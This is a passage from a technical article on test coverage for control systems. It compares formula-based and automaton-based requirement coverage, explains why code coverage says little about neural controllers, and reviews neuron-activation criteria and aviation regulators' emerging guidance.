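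The problem also arises with formulas that someone might reasonably write. For example, the magnet's requirement could be rewritten, without changing its meaning, as "whenever the magnet is above the band it settles in time, and whenever it is below the band it settles in time". The rules now give four obligations: a recovery from above, a recovery from below, and the slow recovery twice, once for each trigger. Suppose the reference only falls during a test, so the magnet leaves the band only on the upper side, and it takes 1.5 seconds to settle each time. The test scores 2/2 on the original formula and 3/4 on the new one.

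The same thing lowered coverage in the flight guidance experiment. One requirement was that the system shall be active in independent mode. Its formula referred to independent mode by a single name, which the model defined with six conditions. The tests had to make the name true but did not have to exercise the six conditions, which is partly why MC/DC of the model stopped at 53.53%. When Whalen and colleagues added a requirement that spelled out the definition, they obtained 13 more tests.

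Research on vacuity has dealt with part of this problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* shows that the original, syntactic definition of vacuity is unreliable when a subformula occurs several times, and replaces it with one based on the model's behaviour. The new definition can determine whether a given subformula mattered, but a coverage score also divides by the number of subformulas, which still depends on how the specification's author wrote the formula.

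The objection rules out comparing percentages across requirements, or across two versions of one requirement, but the units can still be useful. In the magnet example the lower score was more informative, because the test had not tried recovery from below, and an engineer who writes the two directions separately probably regards them as separate risks. Testers can reduce the problem by settling the requirement's wording before they test and by reporting which units were not covered along with the percentage. Bartocci and colleagues instead count the states and transitions of an automaton constructed from the formula.

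## Coverage of an automaton built from the requirement

An automaton can read a trace one sample at a time and track what must still happen for the requirement to hold. After each sample it is in one of finitely many locations, each representing a different situation, such as "nothing is outstanding" or "the magnet has just left the band and must soon return". Bartocci and colleagues translate an STL requirement into such an automaton and use its locations or transitions as coverage units. A subformula obligation can show that the settling clause mattered in some run, while the automaton also shows how close the magnet came to its deadline.

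### The magnet's automaton by hand

Bartocci and colleagues use symbolic automata, whose transitions carry conditions on signal values, such as "error > tolerance". An ordinary automaton needs a separate transition for every input symbol, so it cannot handle a position that can take infinitely many values. Time is measured in samples, and every time bound in the formula must be a whole number of samples.

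With samples one second apart, as in the earlier worked example, an automaton with five locations is enough for the magnet's requirement. Here the outer "always" covers the whole trace, and no error exactly equals the tolerance. Exactly one transition applies to each sample, so each trace follows a single path, starting in Settled.

| Location | Situation | A sample inside the band leads to | A sample outside the band leads to |
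|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | nothing is outstanding | Settled | Out 1 |
| Out 1 | one sample outside | Recovering | Out 2 |
| Out 2 | two samples outside | Recovering | Violated |
| Recovering | one sample inside, one more needed | Settled | Violated |
| Violated | the requirement has failed | Violated | Violated |

If the magnet leaves the band again while the automaton is in Recovering, the automaton moves to Violated because the deadline can no longer be met. For example, if the magnet is outside the band at time 0, inside at time 1 and outside at time 2, no calm second has begun by time 2. Every sample in Violated takes the same transition back to Violated, so the automaton has nine transitions.

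The trace from the worked example had errors of 0.300, 0.100, 0.040, 0.010 and 0.020 against a tolerance of 0.065. It starts in Settled, moves through Out 1, Out 2 and Recovering, then returns to Settled and stays there for the last step. It covers four of the five locations (80%) and five of the nine transitions (56%). The vacuous trace, in which the error never exceeded 0.020, stays in Settled and covers one location (20%) and one transition (11%). A suite with both traces still covers 80% of locations and 56% of transitions, because the first trace already includes the location and transition covered by the second.

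A third test, in which the magnet is outside for only one sample, adds the transition from Out 1 to Recovering and brings transition coverage to 67%. No passing test can increase coverage further, because the missing location and the three missing transitions are reached only when the requirement is violated.

Automaton coverage depends less on a requirement's wording than subformula coverage does. Two formulas with the same meaning have the same smallest deterministic automaton, so if the translation always produces the smallest one, rewriting a requirement doesn't change its location score. Transition scores are less stable, because "the error is too large" can be drawn as a single transition or as two, for above and below. The stability of location scores can also hide gaps in testing. The version of the magnet's requirement that treats recovery from above and from below separately has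 the same five locations, so a suite that tries only one direction loses no location coverage.

### A game between the tester and the system

Any set of traces is enough to measure automaton coverage. Reaching unvisited locations requires a test generator and is difficult because the tester controls only some of the signals. Bartocci and colleagues therefore mark each variable in the formula as an input or an output and treat testing as a game. At each sample, the tester picks the inputs, the system responds with outputs, and both determine the next transition. The tester wins by reaching a chosen target location.

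If the system were an opponent that always picked the least helpful output, the tester could reach few locations. The game is therefore cooperative: the system may happen to help. For a location *q* and a set of locations *S* that already lie on the way to the target, two sets of inputs matter:

$$\begin{aligned}
f(q,S) &= \{\text{inputs that lead from } q \text{ into } S \text{ whatever the output}\}\\
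c(q,S) &= \{\text{inputs that lead from } q \text{ into } S \text{ for at least one output}\}
\end{aligned}$$

In a force location, the tester can guarantee progress, so *f* is not empty. In a cooperative location, *f* is empty but *c* is not, and progress depends on the system's response. The target cannot be reached from a no-hope location, whatever the tester or the system does. Violated is a no-hope location for every other target because nothing leads out of it.

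The algorithm works backwards from a set containing the target. It repeatedly adds every location from which the tester can force a move into the set. When it finds no more, it adds locations that need cooperation, then goes back to looking for forced moves. This order minimizes the number of cooperative steps. Locations that never enter the set are classed as no-hope.

The game does not model the physics, so every output value counts as possible. For the magnet, the tester sets Ref, the system supplies Pos, and each useful transition depends on the error between them. For any Ref, some values of Pos lie inside the band and others lie outside it, so the tester can never force one particular transition. The only force location is Out 1 when the target is Violated, because both of its transitions lead to a location from which one more sample outside the band is a violation. A jump of the reference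 from 1 to 3 would put the magnet outside the band at once, but the strategy does not account for this, and the tester has to discover it by simulation. If the engineer wrote the trigger as a condition on the reference alone, such as "the reference has just jumped by more than 0.5", the tester could force it.

For the cooperative steps, Bartocci and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a randomised search in which a group of candidate inputs moves, on average, towards a better solution each round.

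1. Pick a location that no test has visited and compute a strategy for reaching it.
2. At a force location, ask a constraint solver for an input that works, append it to the test and run the simulation once.
3. At a cooperative location, let the swarm propose values for the next input sample. Each proposal costs one simulation, and the search stops at the first value whose output takes the desired transition.
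4. If the swarm fails, delete that transition from a working copy of the automaton and compute a new strategy.
5. Continue until every location has a visit or the simulation budget runs out.

The generator builds a test one sample at a time, so each search has to find only one sample's inputs, which is a much smaller problem than choosing a whole input signal at once. However, it can miss possible transitions because a location in the automaton doesn't describe the physical state of the system. The magnet can be in Out 1 while moving slowly or fast, and perhaps only the fast magnet goes on to violate the requirement. The procedure accepts the first input that gets it to Out 1, and if the next step fails from there, it abandons a transition that reaching Out 1 differently might have made possible.

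### Two ways to break one requirement

The first experiment in the paper uses two tiny systems with inputs *a* and *b* and outputs *c* and *d*. The requirement applies whenever *a* has been at least 4 for two consecutive samples. If *b* is then zero or negative, *c* must reach 4 at that sample or the next; if *b* is positive, *d* must reach 6 within the same time. The automaton has five locations and fourteen transitions. One location represents waiting for *c*, another represents waiting for *d*, and a third is the error location.

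One system, which computes *c* = 2*a* + *b* and *d* = *a* + 10 − *b*, violates the requirement. With *a* = 4, setting *b* to −8 makes *c* equal to 0, and setting *b* to 9 makes *d* equal to 5, both of which are too low. The generator reached every location within 133 simulations and entered the error location by both routes, once from "waiting for *c*" and once from "waiting for *d*". A falsifier that stops at its first violation would have reported only one of these violations, and an engineer who fixed it could have thought the system then met the requirement.

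The other system computes *c* = *a* and *d* = *a* + *b* + 2, which satisfies the requirement. The generator ran 390 simulations on it and covered two of the five locations (40%) and five of the fourteen transitions (36%). No test suite could cover more, because the other three locations are unreachable. The system is correct, so it never enters the error location. It also always responds immediately, so it never enters the two waiting locations, although the requirement allows it to wait one sample.

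### The aircraft elevator

Bartocci and colleagues then tried the method on a much larger model, an aircraft's elevator control system. Elevators are the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Each of the two elevators has two hydraulic actuators, but only one of them may be active at a time. If an outer actuator or its hydraulics fail, a simpler control law takes over and drives the inner actuator. The model has 426 internal state variables, one input (the pilot's command) and two outputs (the measured positions of the left and right actuators).

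The requirement resembles the one for the magnet. When the pilot's command changes sharply and then stays nearly constant for a set time, the actuator must settle close to the command before a deadline. The tester can force the trigger because it involves only the pilot's command, but the response depends on the system. The automaton has 241 locations.

| Task | Method | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
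| Find a violation | adaptive testing | 32 | violation found |
| Find a violation | falsification by particle swarm | 12,000 | none found |
| Cover locations | adaptive testing | 12,986 | 110 of 241 (46%) |
| Cover locations | random testing | 12,000 | 10 of 241 (4%) |

Adaptive testing took 121 seconds to search for a violation, including 69 seconds to initialise the model, while falsification took 8,854 seconds. Both methods used a particle swarm, so the gap must come mostly from how they used it. The falsifier had to find 40 input values at once, guided by the outcome of the whole trace, whereas the adaptive method used the automaton to choose which condition to satisfy next.

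The margins are still probably larger than they would be against stronger baselines. Falsification tools usually hold the input constant within each of a few segments, but this falsifier didn't. The random tests were at a greater disadvantage because they drew each of the 40 samples independently, while the trigger needs the command to jump and then stay nearly constant. Independent random values seldom do this. If one neighbouring pair in ten were close enough, for instance, five nearly constant steps in a row would occur about once in 100,000 attempts. Random tests that held each value for several samples might have covered far more than ten locations. The paper also reports no repeated runs of these comparisons, although both methods involve chance.

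The swarm's settings made little difference to coverage. Bartocci and colleagues tested nine combinations of swarm size and number of iterations, each with a budget of 1,000 simulations, and every combination reached between 38 and 50 locations.

### When to stop

New locations become rarer as testing goes on. The runs with 1,000 simulations found a new location about once every 20 to 26 simulations. If the unlimited run began at a similar pace, its remaining 11,986 simulations found one only about every 170 to 200. Bartocci and colleagues measured the rate in new locations per minute and suggest that testers stop when it becomes too low to justify further simulation.

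Stopping when the rate of new discoveries drops is a sensible way to manage a testing budget, but a low rate is weak evidence that little remains to be found, because the rate also drops when the search method is poor. Random tests in the same study found only ten locations in 12,000 simulations. The rule would have stopped them early, yet adaptive testing showed that at least 100 more locations were reachable. Estimating statistically how many locations remain undiscovered requires assumptions about how the tester draws the tests, and a search that steers towards its targets violates the simplest of these assumptions.

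### Locations that no test can reach

No correct system reaches the error location, so the tester can easily exclude it from the count, along with the transitions into and out of it. For the magnet with one-second samples, this leaves four locations and six transitions, all of which a correct controller can cover.

Other infeasible locations are harder to recognise because they stand for behaviour that the requirement permits but the system never shows. A magnet controller that always recovers within one sample never visits Out 2, which reflects well on the controller and isn't a gap in the tests. Bartocci and colleagues therefore read the covered part of the automaton as a stricter requirement. For the small correct system, this amounts to the original requirement without the permission to wait one sample. The later journal version, *Adaptive testing for specification coverage and refinement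 in CPS models* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), adds a method that derives this refined requirement automatically.

But a location can also go unvisited because the search failed to find a way to reach it. Adaptive testing left 131 of the elevator's 241 locations unvisited, and nobody knows how many of those the elevator could reach. Bartocci and colleagues say that their procedure is a heuristic and that a failed attempt to take a transition doesn't formally prove the transition is impossible. The refined requirement is also unproven, because it describes what the system did in the tests and may not hold for its other behavior. They also report that most of the effort on the small examples went into transitions that no combination of inputs and outputs could enable.

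### Time bounds and the sampling rate

The magnet's automaton needed only five locations because the samples were one second apart. The competition's simulations take a sample every 0.01 seconds, so the automaton has to count samples. While the magnet is outside the band, the automaton must track how many samples have passed since the magnet left. Once the magnet returns, the automaton must keep that number and also track how long the magnet has been back inside, because the old countdown would resume if the magnet left again.

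Suppose that "eventually" covers *K* sampling steps and the inner "always" covers *L*, with *K* larger than *L*. Counting the situations that can lead to different verdicts later gives

$$N = K + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(K-1-l) + L + 2.$$

The first term counts the locations outside the band. The sum counts the locations for recoveries that the magnet could still interrupt without violating the requirement, and *L* counts those for recoveries where any interruption would violate it. The last two locations are Settled and Violated. The table applies this to a single test in which the magnet leaves the band once, stays out for 1.2 seconds and then settles permanently.

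| Time between samples | Locations | Locations that the test covers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.1 s | 167 | 23 | 14% |
| 0.01 s | 15,152 | 221 | 1.5% |

The magnet behaves the same way in all three rows. The last tenfold increase in sampling rate multiplies the number of locations by roughly ninety, because the automaton keeps two counts and each has ten times as many values. Adding the competition's limit on the outer "always", from second 1 to second 37, would make the automaton even larger, because it would also have to track absolute time.

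Most of the 15,152 locations differ in ways that no engineer would care about, such as whether a recovery began 1.20 or 1.21 seconds after the magnet left the band. A controller that always settles quickly also gets a lower percentage than a slow one under equally thorough testing, because it can't visit the locations near the deadline. Testers could merge locations into coarser groups, such as "less than half the deadline used" and "more than half used", and count the groups, but they would have to choose the boundaries themselves. Sampling less often also shrinks the automaton, but it may miss a brief excursion between two samples.

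### Would it work for a neural controller?

None of these experiments involved a neural controller. The small systems are two lines of arithmetic each, and the elevator model uses conventional control laws and state machines. The measure can be applied to a neural controller unchanged, since it is computed from only the requirement and a set of traces. A tester could feed the automaton 1,500 traces from an unsuccessful falsification run on the magnet and see whether any came near the deadline.

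It is less certain that the test generator would work as well. It has to choose the input at every sample, whereas the competition's stricter format allows only three constant values of Ref. It also needs at least one simulation for every sample it appends. At 0.01 seconds per sample, the shortest violation of the magnet's requirement takes 201 samples, so a single attempt would use more than 200 of the competition's 1,500 simulations even if every step succeeded on the first try. Letting each move of the game last half a second would ease both problems. The swarm also has to find inputs that produce the system outputs the game needs, and Song and colleagues found that existing search methods performed worse on neural controllers than on conventional ones. Experiments are needed to show whether searching one step at a time avoids that difficulty.

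An older approach can guarantee that tests reach certain coverage goals, which the swarm cannot. It works from an LTL specification alone and computes adaptive test strategies, which choose each input based on the outputs so far and reach those goals on every implementation that meets the specification. The same tests therefore work for products from several vendors, or for a system whose exact behaviour is still open. This would suit neural controllers well, since retraining can change a network's behaviour while the requirement stays the same. However, the guarantee covers only goals that the specification lets the tester enforce. The magnet's requirement allows a magnet that follows the reference perfectly and never leaves the band, so no strategy can guarantee a visit to Out 1 on every correct implementation. Bartocci and colleagues' method can still try to reach Out 1 on the particular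 controller being tested.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured automaton coverage on a neural controller. Recent research connects automata with learned controllers, but for training rather than testing. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) deals with learning agents whose goals are expressed as symbolic automata. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) addresses how seldom an agent with a temporal-logic goal receives a reward. It proposes replacing the automaton's location, which tells the agent how far it has progressed, with a learned substitute, and proves that the two are equivalent if the agent's predictions are accurate enough.

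When a neural controller has been trained using an automaton built from the requirement, measuring coverage of that automaton looks technically easy, since it may already exist when testing starts. Reusing it calls for some caution, however. A controller that learned by making progress through the automaton may readily visit the locations on the way to its goal, so high coverage would be unsurprising. And if the engineers wrote the wrong deadline into the requirement, the mistake would affect both the training and the coverage score.

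## Why code coverage does not carry over to neural controllers

Formula parts and automaton locations both come from the requirement, so covering them cannot reveal controller behavior that no requirement mentions. In ordinary software, engineers look for such behavior with structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests executed. However, executing all of a neural controller's code reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned.

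### What structural coverage finds in ordinary software

Suppose a conventional controller for the magnet contains these lines:

```
error = Ref - Pos
if Pos > 2.95:
    current = 0
else:
    current = pid(error)
```

An engineer writes tests from the settling requirement, with references up to 2.8, and the program passes them all. Statement coverage, the share of statements that the tests execute, shows that `current = 0` never ran. Branch coverage, which requires both outcomes of every "if", shows the same gap. The engineer can then find out why the line exists. Perhaps the tests should have included higher references. Perhaps someone added the cut-off to protect the equipment and never wrote down the requirement. Or perhaps the line is left over from an old test rig, in which case the program has an unintended function that would drop the magnet in service.

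DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires structural coverage analysis alongside requirements-based tests. The tests check that the software meets its requirements, and the coverage analysis finds code that the tests do not execute. For the most critical software, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition independently affects its decision. Coverage is only useful if the tests come from the requirements, because a test written just to execute a missed line raises the score without explaining why the line is there.

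### One call executes the whole network

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has 64 ReLUs, and its code can be this short:

```
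function controller(x):
    h1 = relu(W1 * x + b1)
    h2 = relu(W2 * h1 + b2)
    return W3 * h2 + b3
```

Here `x` might hold the requested position, the actual position and the speed. Every call executes all three statements, so statement coverage reaches 100% in the first hundredth of a second of the first simulation. There is no `if` statement, so branch coverage has nothing to measure. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the controller useless, but statement coverage would still be 100%. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network's control flow is too simple to capture what the network learned in training.

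A programmer could also write `relu` as a loop over the neurons that contains `if z < 0: z = 0`. Full branch coverage would need one positive and one negative sum anywhere in the network, which a single call usually supplies. If a compiler unrolled the loop into 64 `if` statements, full coverage would require each neuron to be on in at least one test and off in at least one other. All three versions compute the same current, so the coverage score depends on how the code is written.

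Ordinary code coverage is still useful for the code around the network. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares conventional and neural versions of eight models in Simulink, a tool for building control systems from blocks. The neural versions had more blocks on average, 349 against 289, and slightly more of them were logic blocks. Where an engineer has added a limit on the command or a switch to a backup controller, coverage shows which branches the tests missed, as it does in any other program.

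### Neurons, layers and patterns as units

Since the code is uninformative, researchers have looked for coverage units in the network's activity. The simplest unit is a single neuron, which counts as covered once a test activates it. Neuron coverage takes little computation to measure but is often easy to satisfy. In Sun and colleagues' digit classifiers, images of zeros alone covered more than 90% of the neurons.

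Recording which layers run does not distinguish between tests, because every call to the network runs every layer. A layer-based criterion has to measure the neurons' relative activity instead. One version counts the neurons that rank among the most active few in their layer in at least one test.

A much more demanding unit is the pattern of all the ReLUs, meaning which are on and which are off at one moment. Sun and colleagues compare this to path coverage, which requires tests to follow every possible route through a program. Their small example network shows what a pattern determines. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two hidden layers of three neurons:

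$$\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= \text{relu}(4x_1 + x_2) & b_1 &= \text{relu}(2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3)\\
a_2 &= \text{relu}(-2x_2) & b_2 &= \text{relu}(3a_1 + 6a_2 - 5a_3)\\
a_3 &= \text{relu}(-x_1 + x_2) & b_3 &= \text{relu}(-a_1 + 4a_2 + 9a_3)
\end{aligned}$$

Near the input (0, 1), *a*₁ and *a*₃ are on and *a*₂ is off, so the sum inside *b*₁ simplifies to 7*x*₁ + 3*x*₂. Near (0, −1), only *a*₂ is on, and the same sum becomes 14*x*₂. Each pattern reduces the entire network to a linear formula, and different patterns generally give different formulas.

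A network with 64 ReLUs has at most 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Most of them can't occur, because the neurons share their inputs. In the example, the sums in the three first-layer neurons can't all be positive or all be negative, which rules out two of the eight combinations of signs. If the sum in *a*₂ is positive, *x*₂ must be negative. If the sum in *a*₃ is also positive, *x*₁ must be even more negative, which makes the sum in *a*₁ negative. The same argument with every sign reversed rules out the all-negative case.

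Geometry gives a much lower limit. Each neuron in the first layer switches on one side of a flat boundary in the input space, and *n* such boundaries divide a space of *d* dimensions into at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

pieces. With three inputs and all 64 ReLUs in a single layer, that is 43,745 patterns. With two layers of 32, the first layer makes at most 5,489 pieces. Inside each piece the second layer's sums are linear in the inputs, so the second layer can divide it into at most 5,489 more, for a limit of about 30 million patterns.

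The closed loop further reduces the number of patterns that can occur, because a working controller keeps the plant out of many states where other patterns would occur. Nobody knows in advance how many patterns remain, so the coverage score has no known denominator. Dividing by the limit of 30 million would make the score nearly meaningless. A run of the magnet has about 4,000 samples, so 1,500 runs could cover at most a fifth of that limit even if no pattern repeated.

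Sun and colleagues call pattern coverage computationally intractable because networks have so many dimensions. This is less of an obstacle for a small controller than for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs. A computer could probably list every pattern of a controller with three inputs, but the tester would still have to work out which patterns the closed loop can reach.

### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

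Sun and colleagues looked for a criterion that is harder to satisfy than neuron coverage but easier than pattern coverage. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer that feed into it as its conditions, so a coverage unit is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two adjacent layers of 32 neurons each have 1,024 such pairs.

To cover a pair, a test suite must contain two inputs between which both the earlier and the later neuron change. Each neuron can either switch between on and off or only change its value, so there are four variants. In all of them, every other neuron in the earlier layer must keep the same on or off state.

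| Variant | The earlier neuron | The later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | switches | switches |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes value without switching | switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | switches | changes value without switching |
| Value-value (VV) | changes value without switching | changes value without switching |

The tester decides how large a change in value must be to count. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to change by a factor of at least two for SV and five for VV, and set no minimum for the earlier neuron.

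SS is the closest to MC/DC. For the pair *a*₁ and *b*₁ in the example network, Sun and colleagues use the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). The table gives each neuron's sum before the ReLU, and a neuron whose sum is exactly zero counts as on.

| Input | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | *b*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Between the two inputs, *a*₁ and *b*₁ switch off while *a*₂ stays on and *a*₃ stays off, so the inputs cover the pair (*a*₁, *b*₁). Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that *a*₁ independently affects *b*₁, but the change in *a*₂ is what switched *b*₁ off. If *a*₁ alone had switched off, the sum in *b*₁ would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, and *b*₁ would still have counted as on. The sum fell to −14 because the output of *a*₂, which has a weight of −7, rose from 0 to 2. If only *a*₂ had changed, the sum would have been −13.2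 and *b*₁ would still have switched off.

SS coverage shows that two neurons switched together while no other neuron in the earlier layer did. It doesn't show that one caused the other to switch, because the other neurons in the earlier layer can change a great deal while staying on. The analogy with MC/DC fails here because a Boolean condition can't change while staying true.

### What the tests found

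Sun and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with an accuracy of at least 97%, and generated tests by linear programming. The method starts from one image and fixes most of the on/off pattern, which makes the network linear. It then solves for a second image that covers the chosen pair while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible. Each solution took less than a second on average. The "bugs" were adversarial examples, which in this case were pairs of nearly identical images that the network labelled differently.

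| Criterion | Coverage across the ten networks | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| VS | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| SV | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| VV | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

The tests found errors, but it's hard to tell how much the coverage criteria contributed. The generator looks for the smallest change that meets its coverage goal, and any small change that alters the label counts as a bug. A fair comparison would apply equally small changes to the same images without a coverage goal and measure how often the label changed.

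In another experiment, they measured the SS coverage of ordinary test images, beginning with zeros and adding one digit at a time. Coverage rose steadily as the variety of digits grew, but stayed at about 30% or less. Some of the increase could come from the number of images alone, because each new digit added roughly a thousand images and the number of possible input pairs grows with the square of the number of images. A thousand images spread over all ten digits would have been a useful control.

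They also compared a large convolutional network of 14,208 hidden neurons with a small one of 1,536. SS coverage was almost the same, at 99.7% and 100%, but 1.6% of the tests were adversarial for the large network and 7.6% for the small one. The coverage score did not show which network was more robust.

All of these networks classify images. A tester could measure the same criteria on the magnet's controller by recording the network's inputs at every step and searching the record for suitable pairs. Generating new tests would be much harder. The linear program might return a state in which the requested position is 1.2, the actual position is 2.7 and the magnet is falling fast. The tester controls only the reference, so they would have to find a simulation that reaches that state. The definition of a bug would also have to change. Two nearly identical pictures of a seven should get the same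 label, but two nearly identical states of the magnet may need different currents, so only the trace of the whole closed loop can show whether the controller chose badly.

### What an uncovered neuron means

A branch in a program usually corresponds to a decision that someone made, such as cutting the current above 2.95, and a tester can trace it to a requirement or discover that it has none. A neuron does not correspond to such a decision, because training set its weights to reduce an error or earn more reward, and no requirement mentions it.

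Suppose that one neuron in the magnet's controller stays off in all 1,500 simulations. It may be a neuron that no input can switch on. It may respond only to states that a good controller avoids, or it may produce the correct response to a rare and dangerous disturbance. The missing coverage doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the usual remedies for an uncovered branch don't help much:

- The tester can try to write the missing test, but there is no requirement from which to derive it.
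- The engineer can delete the neuron as one would delete dead code. That would leave every tested run unchanged, but it might make the controller better or worse in states that no test reached.

For a neuron in the first layer, the tester can learn a little more from the weights. If the neuron is on when 1.5·(Ref − Pos) − speed exceeds 2.4, then a magnet at rest switches it on only when it is more than 1.6 below the requested position. The tests evidently lacked a large upward jump in the requested position, and the tester can add one. In deeper layers, the condition for switching on changes from one pattern to the next, so it can rarely be described this simply.

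The percentage can also change when the controller's behaviour does not, for much the same reason that equivalent formulas can give different scores. An engineer can replace one neuron with ten copies and divide their outgoing weights by ten, and the controller will issue exactly the same commands. If the tests cover 60 of 64 neurons, the score is 94%. Replacing one of the four uncovered neurons with ten copies lowers the score on the same tests to 60 out of 73, or 82%.

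Sun and colleagues partly address the lack of meaning in individual neurons by allowing a unit to be a set of neurons that represents a "feature" of the input. This would help if testers could identify the features, but in their experiment on VGG16, a large image classifier, they used arbitrary sets of neurons as the conditions.

### Why internal units may still be worth watching

*Coverage-guided testing*, the practice of choosing new tests that raise coverage, rests on a more modest claim. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, it assumes that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. This requires only that neurons respond differently when the network does something new, not that each neuron correspond to a requirement.

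A good argument supports this for ReLU controllers. Because the network is linear within one activation pattern, the controller acts there like a hand-designed control law with fixed gains. A new pattern usually means that the controller is using gains that no test has tried. If one of those gains has the wrong sign, the controller will push the magnet away from the reference instead of towards it, which is a fault a tester would want to find.

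The argument is weaker for the pattern count as a whole. Neighbouring patterns often differ in a single neuron and give nearly the same command, and the magnet may pass through some of them in a few hundredths of a second, so thousands of new patterns might add very little new behaviour. Internal units therefore seem better suited to suggesting where to test next than to showing that testing is complete. Even using them to suggest tests needs evidence, because the survey of 89 papers lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

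### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation regulators have to decide what evidence can replace a coverage report when the software is a neural network. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists among the main challenges the completeness and representativeness of the data, the robustness of the model, and the absence of "unintended behaviour". Structural coverage helps to find unintended behaviour in ordinary code.

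In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It asks for evidence that

- the system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which it is approved,
- the training and test data are representative of those conditions,
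- the model generalises beyond its training data and is robust, and
- validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

The paper calls for developers to cover the range of data and operating conditions, and for monitoring in service to detect problems that testing missed. It doesn't mention structural coverage. This shift is sensible because an engineer who finds that the tests didn't cover an operating condition, such as icing or a failed sensor, knows what test to add. However, covering operating conditions doesn't fully replace the search for unintended functions, because a network can behave strangely in a small region between two conditions that the tests covered.

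None of this was settled in late 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August.

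The industry standard is also unfinished. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, formed a joint committee to produce guidance on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

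The most advanced parts of this regulatory and standards work do not cover many of the neural controllers that researchers test. Song and colleagues and Shi and colleagues trained theirs with reinforcement learning. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The draft third issue of the concept paper includes reinforcement learning, but as guidance. On the industry side, EUROCAE plans a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

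## Coverage of neuron activity over time

Neurons can help a tester choose the next simulation even though no requirement mentions them. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the simplest measure for this, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017), a tool that searches for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *h* for at least one input in the test set *T*:

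$$NC(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N \mid \exists x\in T:\ o_n(x)>h\}|}{|N|}$$

Here *N* is the set of neurons and *o*ₙ(*x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*.

The definition suits an image classifier, which handles each picture separately. A single run of the magnet calls its controller about 4,000 times, and shuffling those inputs would not change the neuron coverage score. For the magnet, however, it matters a great deal whether the coil current stays high for a second or flips between high and low at every sample. The score also saturates quickly, because 1,500 runs contain about six million inputs and a neuron needs to exceed the threshold on only one of them to count as covered.

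### Eight patterns in a neuron's output

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) proposed eight criteria that take time into account in *FalsifAI*. Two years earlier, they had tried four of them in preliminary experiments on a cruise control, in *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) later adapted all eight to locate faults, in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*. The definitions below are essentially those in the 2025 paper. The output of neuron *n* at time *t* is *o*(*t*), Δ is a duration, and topₖ(*t*) is the set of the *k* neurons with the largest outputs in *n*'s layer at time *t*.

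$$\begin{aligned}
\text{instant:}\quad & \exists t:\ o(t)>h\\
\text{instant top-}k\text{:}\quad & \exists t:\ n\in\text{top}_k(t)\\
\text{timed:}\quad & \exists t\ \forall t'\in[t,t+\Delta]:\ o(t')>h\\
\text{timed top-}k\text{:}\quad & \exists t\ \forall t'\in[t,t+\Delta]:\ n\in\text{top}_k(t')\\
\text{positive differential:}\quad & \exists t_1<t_2\le t_1+\Delta:\ o(t_2)-o(t_1)>h\\
\text{negative differential:}\quad & \exists t_1<t_2\le t_1+\Delta:\ o(t_1)-o(t_2)>h\\
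\text{monotonic increase:}\quad & \exists t\ \forall t_1<t_2\in[t,t+\Delta]:\ o(t_1)<o(t_2)\\
\text{monotonic decrease:}\quad & \exists t\ \forall t_1<t_2\in[t,t+\Delta]:\ o(t_1)>o(t_2)
\end{aligned}$$

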